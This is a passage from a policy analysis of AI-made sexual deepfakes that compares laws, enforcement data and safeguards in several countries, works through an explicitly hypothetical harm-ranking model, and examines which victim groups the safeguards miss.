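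Two of the forums are also imperfect measures. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can include pictures of people who don't exist, and the labels most closely tied to real people, "fakes" and "celebrities", showed no clear change. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, so its numbers were still recovering when the House voted.

Enforcement had also barely begun. The data end almost eight months before platforms had to remove images on request, and Website A doesn't appear to honour such requests anyway. The study is evidence of how forum users reacted to news of a law, but it can't predict how they would react to prosecutions or to fines on the companies that host them.

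### Regular and casual users

Forum data miss most of the people a safeguard might stop. A teenager who uses a phone app to make a fake nude of a classmate and shows it to two friends never posts on Website A, so the data would not change if he gave up when the app disappeared.

Regular users tend to have the skills and contacts to move to another service, while people who act out of curiosity are more likely to give up. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that some Telegram bots tell customers where to go if Telegram removes them. No study has followed both groups after a closure, so the difference between them remains a prediction.

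Suppose a service has 900 casual users who each make one image and 100 regulars who each make 20. When it closes, 10 percent of the casual users and 90 percent of the regulars move to other services. The number of users falls 82 percent, from 1,000 to 180, but the number of images falls only 35 percent, from 2,900 to 1,890. A researcher who watched a forum where only the regulars post would see little change. All three observations would be correct, but the harm prevented would depend on how many different people each group had depicted.

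The companies that serve nudification sites hold data that could show whether users move to another service when one closes. After a service closes, Google could count how many of the accounts that had signed in to it signed in to another within a month, and report separate totals for people who had used the first service once and people who had used it ten times. App stores could do the same for customers of a removed app, and neither would need to publish names. The totals would miss people who switched to a service with a different sign-in, so surveys would have to ask people who admit making such images what they did when a tool stopped working.

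If a store removes an app in one country several months before it does so in another, researchers outside the companies could compare the new cases that schools in both countries report over the same period. If there were fewer cases in the country without the app, and forum activity had not changed, that would be good evidence that casual users had stopped.

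## Judging criminal and civil law against people who make or share the images

When a nudification service closes, its customers can look for another. A law against making or sharing the images applies to them whatever tool they use, including an open-weight model on a home computer that no company can switch off. The law's effect depends on which acts it covers, what a prosecutor has to prove, who can start a case and how often they do.

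### Which acts to make criminal

Most countries that have passed laws on these images began by banning sharing, and a growing minority also punish people who make or request them. Except for Italy's 2025 law, the table's entries come from *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly that compares laws around the world.

| Place | Acts covered | Maximum sentence |
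|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered the image |
| Italy | Sharing that causes unjust harm | 5 years |
| Netherlands | Making, possessing, sharing | 1 year for making or possessing, 2 for sharing |
| England and Wales (Data (Use and Access) Act 2025) | Making, requesting | Short, since only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious offences, can hear these cases |
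| South Korea | Making, possessing, buying, saving, watching | 7 years for making, 3 for the rest |

Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what courts impose, so the middle column matters more than the last. Under Australia's federal law, someone who makes an image and keeps it commits no offence, because making an image only aggravates the offence of transmitting it. Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia make creation itself a crime. Creation offences matter in cases like that of the Minnesota man who kept images of about 80 women on his computer, because no distribution law applied to him.

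A serious objection to punishing creation alone is that making such an image in private resembles a sexual fantasy, which people don't usually regard as wrong. Umbach and colleagues describe this argument by the philosopher Carl Öhman, who thinks the comparison fails once one considers the inequality between men and women. A file also differs from a fantasy because other people can find, copy or steal it, and a woman who learns that it exists can't know whether they have.

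An offence of requesting these images covers people the other offences miss. On a forum, the maker is usually anonymous and may live abroad, while the requester who supplied the photograph may be the victim's colleague or former partner. In England and Wales, the request is a crime even if nobody fulfils it. Fewer than a quarter of requests succeeded on the 4chan board that takes them.

South Korea's law goes furthest because prosecutors can charge people over sexual deepfakes in their possession without proving who made each one. In September 2026, police arrested an officer at a Seoul police station who had allegedly made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew, over more than two years. Jung (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* that investigators found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession. Prosecutors can charge him over all of them.

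Viewing is harder to justify as a crime. A ban would criminalize something that 18 percent of adults in the three-country survey of perpetrators had done, which is deliberately viewing AI-made sexual images of real people, and police would charge only the few whose phones they had seized for some other reason. The public also treats viewing as the least serious act. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents in ten countries to rate various acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). Every act scored above zero on average, but sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 higher than watching one. Where police time is limited, legislators should probably criminalize making and requesting first, then possession, then viewing.

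### Consent or motive

In Ireland, sharing an intimate image without consent is a crime only if the person who shared it meant to cause harm or was reckless about causing it. In England and Wales, the new offence requires no proof of motive. The prosecutor must show that the defendant intentionally made or requested the image without the person's consent and without reasonably believing that the person had consented.

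The difference matters because many people make these images for fun. Only about a quarter of the creators and sharers in the three-country survey had wanted to destroy someone's reputation, so if a law required intent to harm, as many as three quarters of offenders might truthfully deny it. A law that also covered recklessness would cover some of them, but prosecutors would have to show that the offender saw the risk. Idris, the interviewee who believed his joke about a friend was harmless, could have truthfully denied both intent and recklessness.

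Critics can object that an offence based on lack of consent alone convicts a thoughtless 18-year-old of the same crime as a man waging a campaign against his former wife. It does, but courts can sentence the two very differently. Motive is much easier to use as a reason for a heavier or lighter sentence than to prove as a condition of conviction.

### Who can start a case

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made it an offence to cause someone unjust harm by sharing, without their consent, AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices that could pass as genuine. The authorities can usually prosecute only if the victim files a formal complaint, normally within three months of learning of the offence. They can prosecute without a complaint in some cases, such as when the victim is incapable because of age or illness.

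The Italian rule leaves the decision to the victim, who has the most to lose from a trial. A prosecution can draw attention to images she doesn't want discussed, and some victims don't report because they can't bear to have an official look at the picture. But a victim can't complain about an image she doesn't know exists, and a former partner can pressure her to withdraw a complaint. Many victims who do know about the images also won't go to the police. In Thorn's survey of Americans aged 13 to 20, the share of victims who had reported the offender to the police was 32 percentage points lower than the share of other respondents who expected that they themselves would.

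South Korean police investigate without waiting for complaints. NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) reports that they ran 377 undercover investigations into online sexual offences in six months and arrested 181 people as a result, about 12 percent of all those they caught. Since June 2025, they have been able to work undercover in cases with adult victims too. The case against the Seoul officer began that way, with a police inquiry into a Telegram chat room.

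A sensible compromise is to let the state investigate on its own initiative but give the victim a strong say in whether the case goes to trial, and anonymity if it does. Investigators would still find the files, tell the other people depicted and delete the copies, even if the first victim does not want to take part in a prosecution.

### Civil claims for damages

In a civil claim the victim decides whether to go to court, and she needs less proof than a prosecutor does. The main current proposal is the DEFIANCE Act in the United States. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of where members of Congress stand, summarises its terms. The victim could sue anyone who knowingly created or distributed a sexually explicit deepfake of her, asked for and received one, or kept one in order to distribute it. The defendant would need to have known that she did not consent, or to have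 recklessly ignored whether she did, and labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could use a pseudonym and would have to sue within ten years of discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later.

The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House of Representatives had still not voted on it by early December. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends. Until the bill becomes law, Americans depicted in synthetic intimate images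 depend on state laws, because the federal right to sue that Congress created in 2022 covers only real ones.

A time limit of ten years from discovery suits hidden images far better than Italy's three months. The damages are worth less than they appear, because a court can't collect money the defendant doesn't have. Suppose a victim has a 60 percent chance of winning $150,000 from a man who could pay only a tenth of it. Her claim is worth about $9,000 on average, which may not cover her lawyer. The court could order him to pay her legal fees, but they would have to come from the same limited funds. She also has to know who he is. Damages are therefore most useful against people with property and a reputation, such as a colleague or a former husband, and hardly any use against an anonymous forum user or a schoolboy.

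### Evidence on deterrence

Two studies suggest that these laws may not do enough to deter people. Umbach and colleagues found that respondents in countries with specific legislation still reported being victims and perpetrators, and took this as a sign that the laws are not an adequate deterrent. Shultz's audit of national parliamentarians found that women were no less exposed in countries with laws against deepfakes.

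The differences between the ten countries can't be read as the effect of law, because they would then suggest that the laws caused the abuse, which nobody concludes. Australia (3.7 percent) and South Korea (3.1 percent) had the highest shares of people reporting a deepfake video of themselves, and both had relevant laws in 2023. Belgium had no such law and had the lowest shares of both victims (0.7 percent) and admitted perpetrators (0.3 percent).

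One likely reason for the pattern is that legislatures act where the problem is already bad. If 4 percent of adults in one country were victims each year and 2 percent in another, a law that prevented a quarter of the abuse in the first country would lower its rate to 3 percent. That would still be well above the second country's rate, so a survey comparing the two would make an effective law look useless.

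It is also unclear which respondents the laws covered. According to Umbach and colleagues, only four American states had laws specifically against deepfake pornography. About three quarters of Americans lived in the other states. In Australia the law varied by state and territory. Respondents could report acts from any time since they turned 18, so some of those acts probably came before any law.

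The parliamentary audit has a different weakness. It searched websites that anyone in the world can post to, so it tested whether a country's law protects its politicians from people everywhere. A Swedish law does little to deter a man in Brazil from making images of a Swedish politician, but it could still stop many people in Sweden from making images of their classmates. Even for politicians the result is unsettled, because Shultz's earlier article on eight democracies suggested the opposite.

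A better study would measure the same places before and after a law changes, and compare them with similar places where it stays the same. The UK offers a good opportunity because England and Wales already have a creation offence, while Bailie reports that Scotland has only consulted on one and Northern Ireland plans to add one to a bill. People in all four nations use the same apps and follow much of the same news. It is too late to collect a baseline in England, but researchers could survey adults in Scotland now about what they have done in the past year. They could then repeat the survey after the law changes, with England as the comparison. Reliably detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent in Scotland alone would take about 11,000 respondents each time, and the comparison with England would need more.

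### South Korean enforcement

South Korea has the fullest enforcement figures, and they show that case counts are a poor measure of the amount of abuse. In late August 2024, news broke that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing AI-made sexual images of people they knew. The Korea Times (2024) reported that police received 812 reports of deepfake sex crimes from January to late September, 367 of them in roughly the last four weeks, a jump from about 13 a week to almost 90. Abuse cannot have risen sevenfold in a month, so most of the increase must have come from people looking for images and deciding to report them.

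That autumn the National Assembly raised the penalties and made it a crime to possess or watch the images, and police began a year-long crackdown on all kinds of online sexual offences. By October 2025 they had solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported cases, booked 3,557 suspects and detained 221 of them, according to The Korea Herald. Police detected 50.1 percent more cases than a year earlier (Financial News, *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence*, 2025). Some of that rise was inevitable, because more officers were looking for offences and the law now covered acts that had been legal a year before.

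Police solved a little over nine cases a day in the newest period, practically the same rate as in the previous one. Between November 17, 2025 and October 31, 2026, they solved 3,267 cases and caught 3,430 people, according to 이데일리's *`아동성착취물 2000개` 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026). These totals look slightly better than the previous ones, but they cover 16 fewer days.

For deepfakes alone, police said in June 2026 that offences had fallen compared with the same months a year earlier, though NewsTomato gives no number. The earlier months came soon after the Telegram scandal, when people were still reporting old images, so a fall was likely even without deterrence. By August, the media regulator had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review, more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). Offences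 could fall while videos rise if fewer offenders are making more videos each, or if the regulator is finding more copies. These figures therefore don't show whether the law deters some people or hardly anyone.

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. For synthetic images, a rough estimate of that likelihood is the share of victims who know about the image, times the share of those who report it, times the share of reported cases that police solve. If half of victims know, 39 percent of those report (the figure from the ten-country survey, which includes reports to websites) and police solve 77 percent, as in South Korea, then offenders face at most a 15 percent chance of being caught. Doubling the maximum sentence would not change this estimate, but increasing the reporting share to 60 percent would raise it to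 about 23 percent.

Offenders who use foreign services are harder to catch. Jung (2026) reports in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* that South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to 58 percent. South Korea was invited in 2023 to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, but has not joined, and a Seoul police team leader has asked the government to do so.

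### Young offenders

About half of the people South Korean police caught in the 2024–25 crackdown were teenagers. Among those caught for deepfakes, the share was nearly 62 percent, according to *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025). In the first nine months of 2024, it was 84 percent (324 of 387 suspects). The fall doesn't show that teenagers were stopping, because by then police could also book adults who had only possessed or watched the images.

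Arrest figures probably exaggerate teenagers' share of offending. A boy who makes pictures of girls in his class and shares them is easy to identify, because the victims know who has their photographs. An adult who keeps the images to himself, or posts them anonymously on a foreign site, may never be arrested.

Ignorance of the law explains part of the problem. In Thorn's survey, 19 percent of young people thought it legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of someone else. They were wrong if the person depicted was under 18, because American federal law already banned sexual images altered to show an identifiable child. If the person was an adult, they might have been right in some states at the time. Most respondents knew or assumed that it was illegal, so lessons about the law can correct a mistake that only about one in five makes. The Seoul team leader said that many young suspects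 did not realise they were committing a serious offence and had treated the images as entertainment to share with friends. Suspects have an obvious reason to say this, but the claim fits what perpetrators elsewhere say about their motives.

The first argument for prosecuting teenagers is the harm to their victims, who are usually teenagers too. A 15-year-old girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her is harmed no less because the boy who made it is also 15. Police can seize phones and find out who else has copies, which a head teacher can't do. A school may also be tempted to keep the matter quiet to protect its reputation. Foolishness doesn't explain every young offender's conduct either, since the 2024 suspects included two teenagers whom police arrested for selling deepfakes on Telegram.

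Opponents point out that legislators wrote the offences with adults in mind. Such an image of a classmate counts as child sexual abuse material in many countries, and a conviction for making it can still affect a 14-year-old in adulthood. Harsh consequences may also discourage reporting, because a girl may want the pictures removed but not want a boy she has known for years to go to court. Fear of adults' reactions is already a barrier. Only 48 percent of the teenage victims in Thorn's survey told a parent or another trusted family member, although 72 percent of teenagers who had not been victims expected that they would.

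Some offenders are too young to prosecute. Among the South Korean suspects of 2024, 66 were under 14 and so exempt from criminal punishment. In July 2026, South Korean police identified eight boys at one middle school who had made and shared deepfakes of ten girls there, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). Police sent the four boys aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to a juvenile court.

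Schools can act on the day they learn of the images. They can separate the boy from the girl without making her change class, have copies deleted, and offer her counselling and help with removal requests. Thorn recommends that every school have a written procedure for this. But no study has compared pupils whom police prosecuted with pupils whom schools dealt with, so nobody knows which approach leads to fewer repeat offences. The team at University College Cork also had not tried its online exercise on secondary school pupils.

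These approaches can be combined, and the victim needs the school's help whether or not the police are involved. Prosecutors should be able to drop a first case against a minor who made a few images, deleted them and cooperated, in return for supervised education. Threats, sales and repeated abuse are reasons to prosecute anyone the law considers old enough. South Korean police have told officers assigned to schools to teach prevention, which is a good use of them if pupils can also go to them for help.

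### What a law does besides deter

An offence can help victims even if it deters no one. Hannah Grundy's abuser was sentenced to nine years for misusing a telecommunications service, a charge that describes the means he used and not what he did to her. A specific offence makes clear to everyone involved, including a doubtful police officer, that a woman in her position has suffered a crime. It also contradicts a common belief that a fake matters less than a real image. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents in the ten-country survey rated secretly filming or photographing somebody 0.56 points more deserving of criminal treatment than making a deepfake.

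A law also gives police, schools and employers grounds to act. Police can get a warrant to search a computer, and may find victims who would otherwise never have known. A school or employer can discipline someone without having to argue about whether he did anything wrong. In the first six months of their latest crackdown, South Korean police asked the regulator and the national victim support centre to have 37,687 images and videos deleted or blocked.

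Police in one country often can't get help from another unless the act is a crime in both. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, which should make cooperation easier, but it doesn't require them to criminalise making deepfakes without sharing them. A Dutch investigator pursuing someone only for making one may therefore still find that the other country has no matching offence.

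In the ten-country survey, slightly more of the victims who had reported the abuse wanted the imagery taken down than wanted the perpetrator punished. An order to delete every copy may matter more to victims who want removal than a criminal sentence would. Legislators can let civil courts issue that order without waiting for a conviction, as the DEFIANCE Act would.

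## Ranking the safeguards: a worked example

Laws against creating synthetic intimate images and stricter company filters are both meant to reduce the same harm. We can compare them using the formula for harm prevented, but most of the numbers it requires don't exist yet. This example uses 1,000 invented cases to show how the calculation works and which guesses determine the ranking.

### The formula

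For a safeguard that stops images from being made:

*harm prevented = cases reached × share stopped × (1 − displacement) × severity weight*

In symbols, *H = N × s × (1 − d) × w*. A case is one person depicted, however many images of her there are. *N* is the number of cases made by the route the safeguard covers, and *s* is the share of them it stops. *d* is the share of stopped cases in which the maker then depicts the same person by other means. If a safeguard covers 100 cases with a weight *w* of 2 and stops half of them, but the maker turns to other means in a fifth of those stopped, it prevents 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 80 points of harm.

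Removal happens after the image exists, so it cannot prevent a case. The formula therefore uses the share of harm averted, *a*, in place of the share of cases stopped. Reposting lowers *a* and is not counted as displacement. If removal depends on victims reporting the image, the formula also includes the share who report, *r*, and becomes *H = N × r × a × w*. When a safeguard covers several routes with different weights, planners should calculate each route separately and add the results.

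### A thousand cases

Suppose makers depict 600 people with nudification services, 150 with mainstream assistants and 250 with open-weight models that they run privately. No study measures how victims are divided among these routes, so this split is a guess. A nudification service that runs on an open-weight model counts as a service, because closing it would affect the maker.

Cases from services get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 3. One argument for this is that many customers of the services show a picture to a few friends, while an assistant built into a social network can publish it where people who know the victim will see it, and people who run their own models may post videos for an audience. The total harm is 1,200 + 450 + 750 = 2,400 points.

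| Safeguard | Calculation | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in mainstream assistants | 150 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 3 | 270 |
| Removal without waiting for a report | (150 × 3 + 120 × 2) × ⅓ | 230 |
| Action against nudification services | 600 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 | 180 |
| Law that deters makers | 2,400 × 0.05 | 120 |
| Removal on the victim's report | (150 × 3 + 120 × 2) × 0.388 × ⅓ | 89 |

The best of these prevents only about 11 percent of the harm. The estimate for the law has no displacement term because the law applies whichever tool the maker uses.

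Only one of the inputs comes from a measurement.

| Input | Value | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases by route | 600, 150, 250 | Assumed | None |
| Severity weights | 2, 3, 3 | Assumed | Surveys compare the harm to men and women, but not by route |
| Refusal: share stopped | 80% | Assumed | After xAI's restrictions, the share of Grok images showing minimal attire fell from 53 to about 10 percent, but that counts images |
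| Refusal: displacement | 25% | Assumed | None for casual users |
| Services: share stopped | 30% | Assumed | Counts of apps removed, which don't show how many users gave up |
| Services: displacement | 50% | Assumed | Forum activity did not fall after MrDeepFakes closed |
| Service cases that removal reaches | 120 of 600 | Assumed | None |
| Victims who report | 38.8% | Measured | The ten-country survey of 2023, for all image-based sexual abuse |
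| Harm that removal averts | One third | Assumed | None |
| Makers whom the law deters | 5% | Assumed | Comparisons between countries cannot show it |

The measured input also overstates the benefit of removal on report, because it includes victims who went only to the police. If we count only the 14 percent or so who reported to get an image taken down, removal on report prevents about 32 points instead of 89.

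The 80 percent is a share of people. Because people can try again after a refusal, a filter would have to block far more than 80 percent of requests to stop 80 percent of them. The 150 cases must also be ones that still happen despite companies' existing filters. If an assistant already refuses most abusive requests, the users who still succeed are probably more persistent, so stopping 80 percent of them will be harder.

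Removal without a report is an upper limit that platforms can't fully reach, because they can't tell from a new picture whether the person in it agreed. Hash matching comes closest. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, decided in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) to recommend it to certain services, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. But somebody still has to identify the first copy, so such a system's true value is between 89 and 230 points.

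### Changing the inputs

Action against services ranks above refusal if it stops more than 45 percent of service cases, with everything else unchanged. At the original 30 percent, it also ranks above refusal if displacement from those services falls below a quarter. If half of the people an assistant refused went elsewhere, instead of a quarter, refusal would fall to 180 points and the two would tie.

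Some evidence suggests that displacement could be much higher than half. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* describes what happened after the two 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking, when two large sites for sex advertisements closed. Within months, the numbers of commercial sex advertisements and of visitors to offshore sites had risen significantly. If everyone who loses a nudification service finds another, action against services prevents nothing. But people who sell sex for a living have a stronger reason to find a new site than a teenager who wanted to make one fake image as a joke, so the precedent is better evidence about the regular customers of nudification services than about such teenagers.

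The ranking depends just as much on the guess about routes. If assistants account for fewer than about 107 of the 1,000 cases, and services account for the difference, action against services ranks higher. A planner would need to know whether assistants' true share is 10 or 15 percent, which nobody knows.

The law covers all 2,400 points, so it would overtake every other safeguard in the table if it deterred a little over 11 percent of cases. The available studies aren't precise enough to distinguish a deterrence rate of 5 percent from one of 11 percent.

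Larger changes to the example produce different orders:

| Safeguard | Starting case | Service cases weigh 3 | Service cases weigh 4 | Open-weight share doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in assistants | 270 | 270 | 270 | 180 |
| Removal without a report | 230 | 270 | 310 | 153 |
| Action against services | 180 | 270 | 360 | 120 |
| Law | 120 | 150 | 180 | 130 |
| Removal on report | 89 | 105 | 120 | 59 |

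The middle two columns give more weight to images shared among acquaintances and assume that most of those images come from services. The Australian interviews support the extra weight, because several victims worried more about who might see the image than about how many people did. The three leading safeguards tie at a weight of 3, and action against services leads clearly at 4.

The tie at 3 occurs because refusal and action against services each prevent 90 cases in the example, and removal without a report averts as much harm as preventing 90 cases would. Refusal leads in the starting case only because of the decision to count an image made with an assistant as one and a half times as serious as one made with a service.

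Raising the weight for every service case may also make removal look more effective than it is. If the weight rises to 3 only for the 480 service cases that never reach a cooperating platform, removal without a report stays at 230 and action against services reaches 252.

In the last column, open-weight models account for 500 cases, services for 400 and assistants for 100, with services and assistants in the same proportion to each other as before. Every safeguard except the law loses about a third of its value, while the law gains slightly and overtakes action against services. Refusal still ranks first, but it now prevents only 7 percent of the 2,600 total points. The open-weight share could grow like this if the tools became as easy to use as an app, or if closing services led their customers to learn to run a model themselves.

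### Checking the method against published ones

Regulators already use a similar formula. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) estimates the benefit of default settings that make it harder for strangers to groom children online. It multiplies the expected number of physical abuse cases that begin with grooming on a service by the expected percentage reduction and by the social cost of one case.

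For a service with a million child users in the UK, the calculation starts from an estimate that 0.32 percent of children who use risky services suffer such abuse in a year. A child uses about ten of these services, so Ofcom attributes a tenth of the risk to each, which gives 320 cases a year for this service. A reduction of 5 to 10 percent prevents 16 to 32 of them. At £107,731 per case, preventing them is worth £1.7 million to £3.4 million a year, compared with an annual cost of about £128,000.

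The terms correspond closely to those in the formula for harm prevented, with money in place of severity points. Ofcom assumes a much smaller effect than the example does, a reduction of 5 to 10 percent, because users can change default settings and perpetrators have other ways of finding children. In the example, after displacement, action against services prevents 15 percent of its cases and refusal prevents 60 percent. A refusal is harder to get around than a default setting, so a higher figure is reasonable, but 60 percent is six times Ofcom's highest figure. If the net effect of refusal were below 40 percent, it would rank below action against services. If it were 10 percent, refusal would prevent 45 points and rank last.

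Ofcom also handles displacement differently. Its formula has no term for it, but the regulator extended the measure to every service with a high risk of grooming, whatever its size, partly because perpetrators would otherwise move to smaller services. Planners can therefore partly control displacement. In the example, the quarter of assistant users who go elsewhere would find it harder to do so if regulators were acting against nudification services at the same time.

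Another useful habit of Ofcom's is to calculate a low and a high scenario. Applying this to the example, with ranges that are themselves guesses, gives:

| Safeguard | Low scenario | High scenario | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in assistants | Stops 60%, half displaced | Stops 90%, a tenth displaced | 135 to 365 |
| Removal without a report | Averts a sixth of the harm | Averts half | 115 to 345 |
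| Action against services | Stops 10%, nine tenths displaced | Stops 50%, a quarter displaced | 12 to 450 |
| Law | Deters 1% | Deters 10% | 24 to 240 |
| Removal on report | 14% report, a sixth averted | 60% report, half averted | 16 to 207 |

Action against services has both the best and the worst result. Refusal has the highest minimum, which gives a cautious planner a reason to start with it, though it may not turn out to be the best. That minimum depends on 150 cases coming from assistants. With 50 cases, it would be 45 points.

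The best-known published method for weighting severity is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which comes from policing. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that the index scores each offence by the starting point for a prison sentence, in days, under the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. Homicide starts at 15 years and scores 5,475, while an offence that leads to a fine scores between 1 and 3. London's Metropolitan Police uses the scores to decide which men suspected of violence against women to pursue first.

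The index doesn't support the weights of 2 and 3, because it scores offences, and sharing an intimate image is the same offence whichever tool made the picture. With equal weights, the top three safeguards tie again. The index's scores for the newest offences are also provisional. Its February 2026 update covers Online Safety Act offences, including sharing intimate images, but uses the weights of similar offences where no sentencing guidelines exist yet.

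The index's creators argue that any measure of harm should meet a democratic standard, be reliable and cost its users little. Weights that a planner makes up cost little but are neither democratic nor reliable. A better procedure might borrow from public health. *Development of Policy-Relevant Indicators for Injury Prevention in British Columbia* describes how a provincial committee scored 43 causes of injury, then compared the top ten in pairs and voted on which of each pair deserved priority, as a "sober second thought". A regulator could ask a panel that includes victims to compare pairs of cases, such as a fake nude seen by ten classmates and one seen by 10,000 strangers, and derive the weights from the answers.

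### Errors in ranking

The safeguards' separate results can't be added together, because a platform can't remove an image that an assistant refused to make. In the example, refusal, removal without a report and the law would prevent 270, 150 and 22.5 of the 450 points of harm from assistants if each were used alone. Adding these to get 442.5 points would overstate their combined effect. If the law deters 5 percent first, 427.5 points remain. Refusal reduces them to 171 and removal to 114, so the three together prevent 336 points, or about 75 percent.

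Overlap can also change which safeguard should come second. Scored separately, removal without a report gets 230 points and action against services gets 180. But once assistants refuse most requests, there are fewer images to remove, so removal gets only 140, while action against services still gets 180. A planner should therefore choose the best safeguard, then recalculate the others as though it were already in place before choosing the next.

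Ranking safeguards by image counts is another common error. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok was generating more than 6,700 images an hour. They also cite a 2026 count of about 600 students affected by synthetic intimate images at nearly 90 schools worldwide. Assuming one image per student, all the school cases would equal less than six minutes of Grok's output. But the school count covers only cases that came to light, and Grok's images may show the same women many times.

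Counting views is an improvement. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) recommends measuring how often users see violating posts, rather than how many exist, and then adjusting for severity. It acknowledges that this measure ignores who the user is. That matters a great deal here, because a view by the victim's manager would count the same as a view by a stranger abroad.

A ranking by harm prevented also leaves out cost. Suppose that better refusal costs £900,000 and action against services costs £300,000. Refusal then prevents 0.3 points for every £1,000 and action against services prevents 0.6, so a regulator with a limited budget should start with the services. Real costs vary at least that much. Ofcom estimates that building a hash-matching system for child sexual abuse material costs from £17,000 to £339,000, depending on wages and how long the work takes. A developer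 can't fund policing, so it should compare only the measures open to it, while a legislature can choose among all of them.

Finally, a safeguard can harm people whose pictures are lawful. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises services that use hash matching to consider how a mistake would harm the user, including through lost access or income, and how quickly they could reverse it. They should weigh this against the severity of the abuse and the delay human review might cause. A service that matches loosely, to catch more altered copies, probably needs more reviewers.

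Planners can subtract these mistakes from each safeguard's total. If removal without a report also took down 100 lawful pictures belonging to people who earn a living from them, and each mistake counted as 1 point, the total for removal would fall from 230 to 130, below that for action against services. Refusal would lose much less, because each mistake takes only a few minutes of a user's time. If each counted as a thousandth of a point, 10,000 wrongly refused edits would subtract 10 points.

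## Checking which groups the safeguards leave unprotected

Refusal in mainstream assistants came first in the worked example, with 270 of 2,400 points. All of that benefit goes to the 150 people whose images were made with an assistant, and the other 850 get none. The total doesn't show this because it adds up the harm prevented without recording who was protected.

Adding safeguards may not help, because the same people can fall outside several of them. A sex worker who can't safely give her legal name on a removal form may also find that the police dismiss her complaint. A planner can check for this by listing groups against safeguards and asking whether a member of each group would benefit as much as the average victim. In the table, "full" means as much benefit, "less" means less benefit, and "none" means almost no benefit. The ratings are judgments.

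| Group | Refusal in assistants | Action against services | Removal on report | Law | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and boys threatened for money | Less | Less | Less | Less | The harm begins with a threat, before anyone posts a picture |
| Adult performers and paid creators | Less | Less | Less | Less | Forms ask for a legal name, and rules protect the face but not the body |
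| People sexualized without nudity | Less | Less | Less | Less | Many rules define an intimate image by nudity |
| People whose images stay in private chats | Full | Full | Less | Less | No moderator sees the image |
| People who never find out | Full | Full | None | Less | Nobody complains |
| Children targeted by classmates | Full | Full | Less | Less | Pictures pass between phones, and some offenders are too young to prosecute |
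| LGBTQ+ people who are not out | Full | Full | Less | Less | Reporting may reveal their sexuality |
| Disabled people | Full | Full | Less | Less | Forms and police interviews may be inaccessible |
| People in countries or languages with little support | Less | Less | Less | Less | Deadlines and offences stop at borders |

Removing images after they are reported leaves a gap in every row because it depends on the victim taking action. Safeguards on creating the images have the fewest gaps because they work without her involvement.

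### Men and boys threatened for money

*Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) reports that 14.5 percent of adults in the ten-country survey had been threatened with the sharing of an intimate image of them, including 15.7 percent of men and 13.2 percent of women. These figures cover threats made for any purpose, with real or fake images. Only 1.2 percent of respondents, or about one in twelve of those threatened, reported a threat involving a deepfake video, and that count excludes still images.

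The New Daily (2024) reports that the most common perpetrator, for both men and women, was a current or former partner. Most of these people were not victims of professional blackmailers, so the 15.7 percent is not the share of men whom strangers have blackmailed for money.

Evidence on extortion for money comes from other sources. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* summarises research in which offenders more often extorted money from men through fake romances and coerced women with hacked or shared images. In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a free service called Report Remove. It received 394 reports of blackmail in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before, and boys aged 14 to 17 accounted for 98 percent of them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026). The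 total for the first half of 2026 was higher still.

Those 394 children had sent a real picture, but a blackmailer no longer needs one. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse, has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender made one instead. Fortune (2026) also describes victims receiving realistic pictures of themselves that they never took. Neither source gives the number of such cases.

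Filters do little to deter extortionists, and removal deadlines start too late for victims, who need help in the hours after the threat. But an extortionist usually has to show the victim the image to make the threat credible, which gives the victim a copy to fingerprint before anyone posts it.

Much of the gap would close if a 24-hour advice service fingerprinted the image and platforms froze the threatening account. Britain's 394 reports a year, about one a day, would need few staff, but someone would have to be on duty at night. Freezing accounts on an unproven accusation would also lock some innocent people out for a day or two.

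### Adult performers and paid creators

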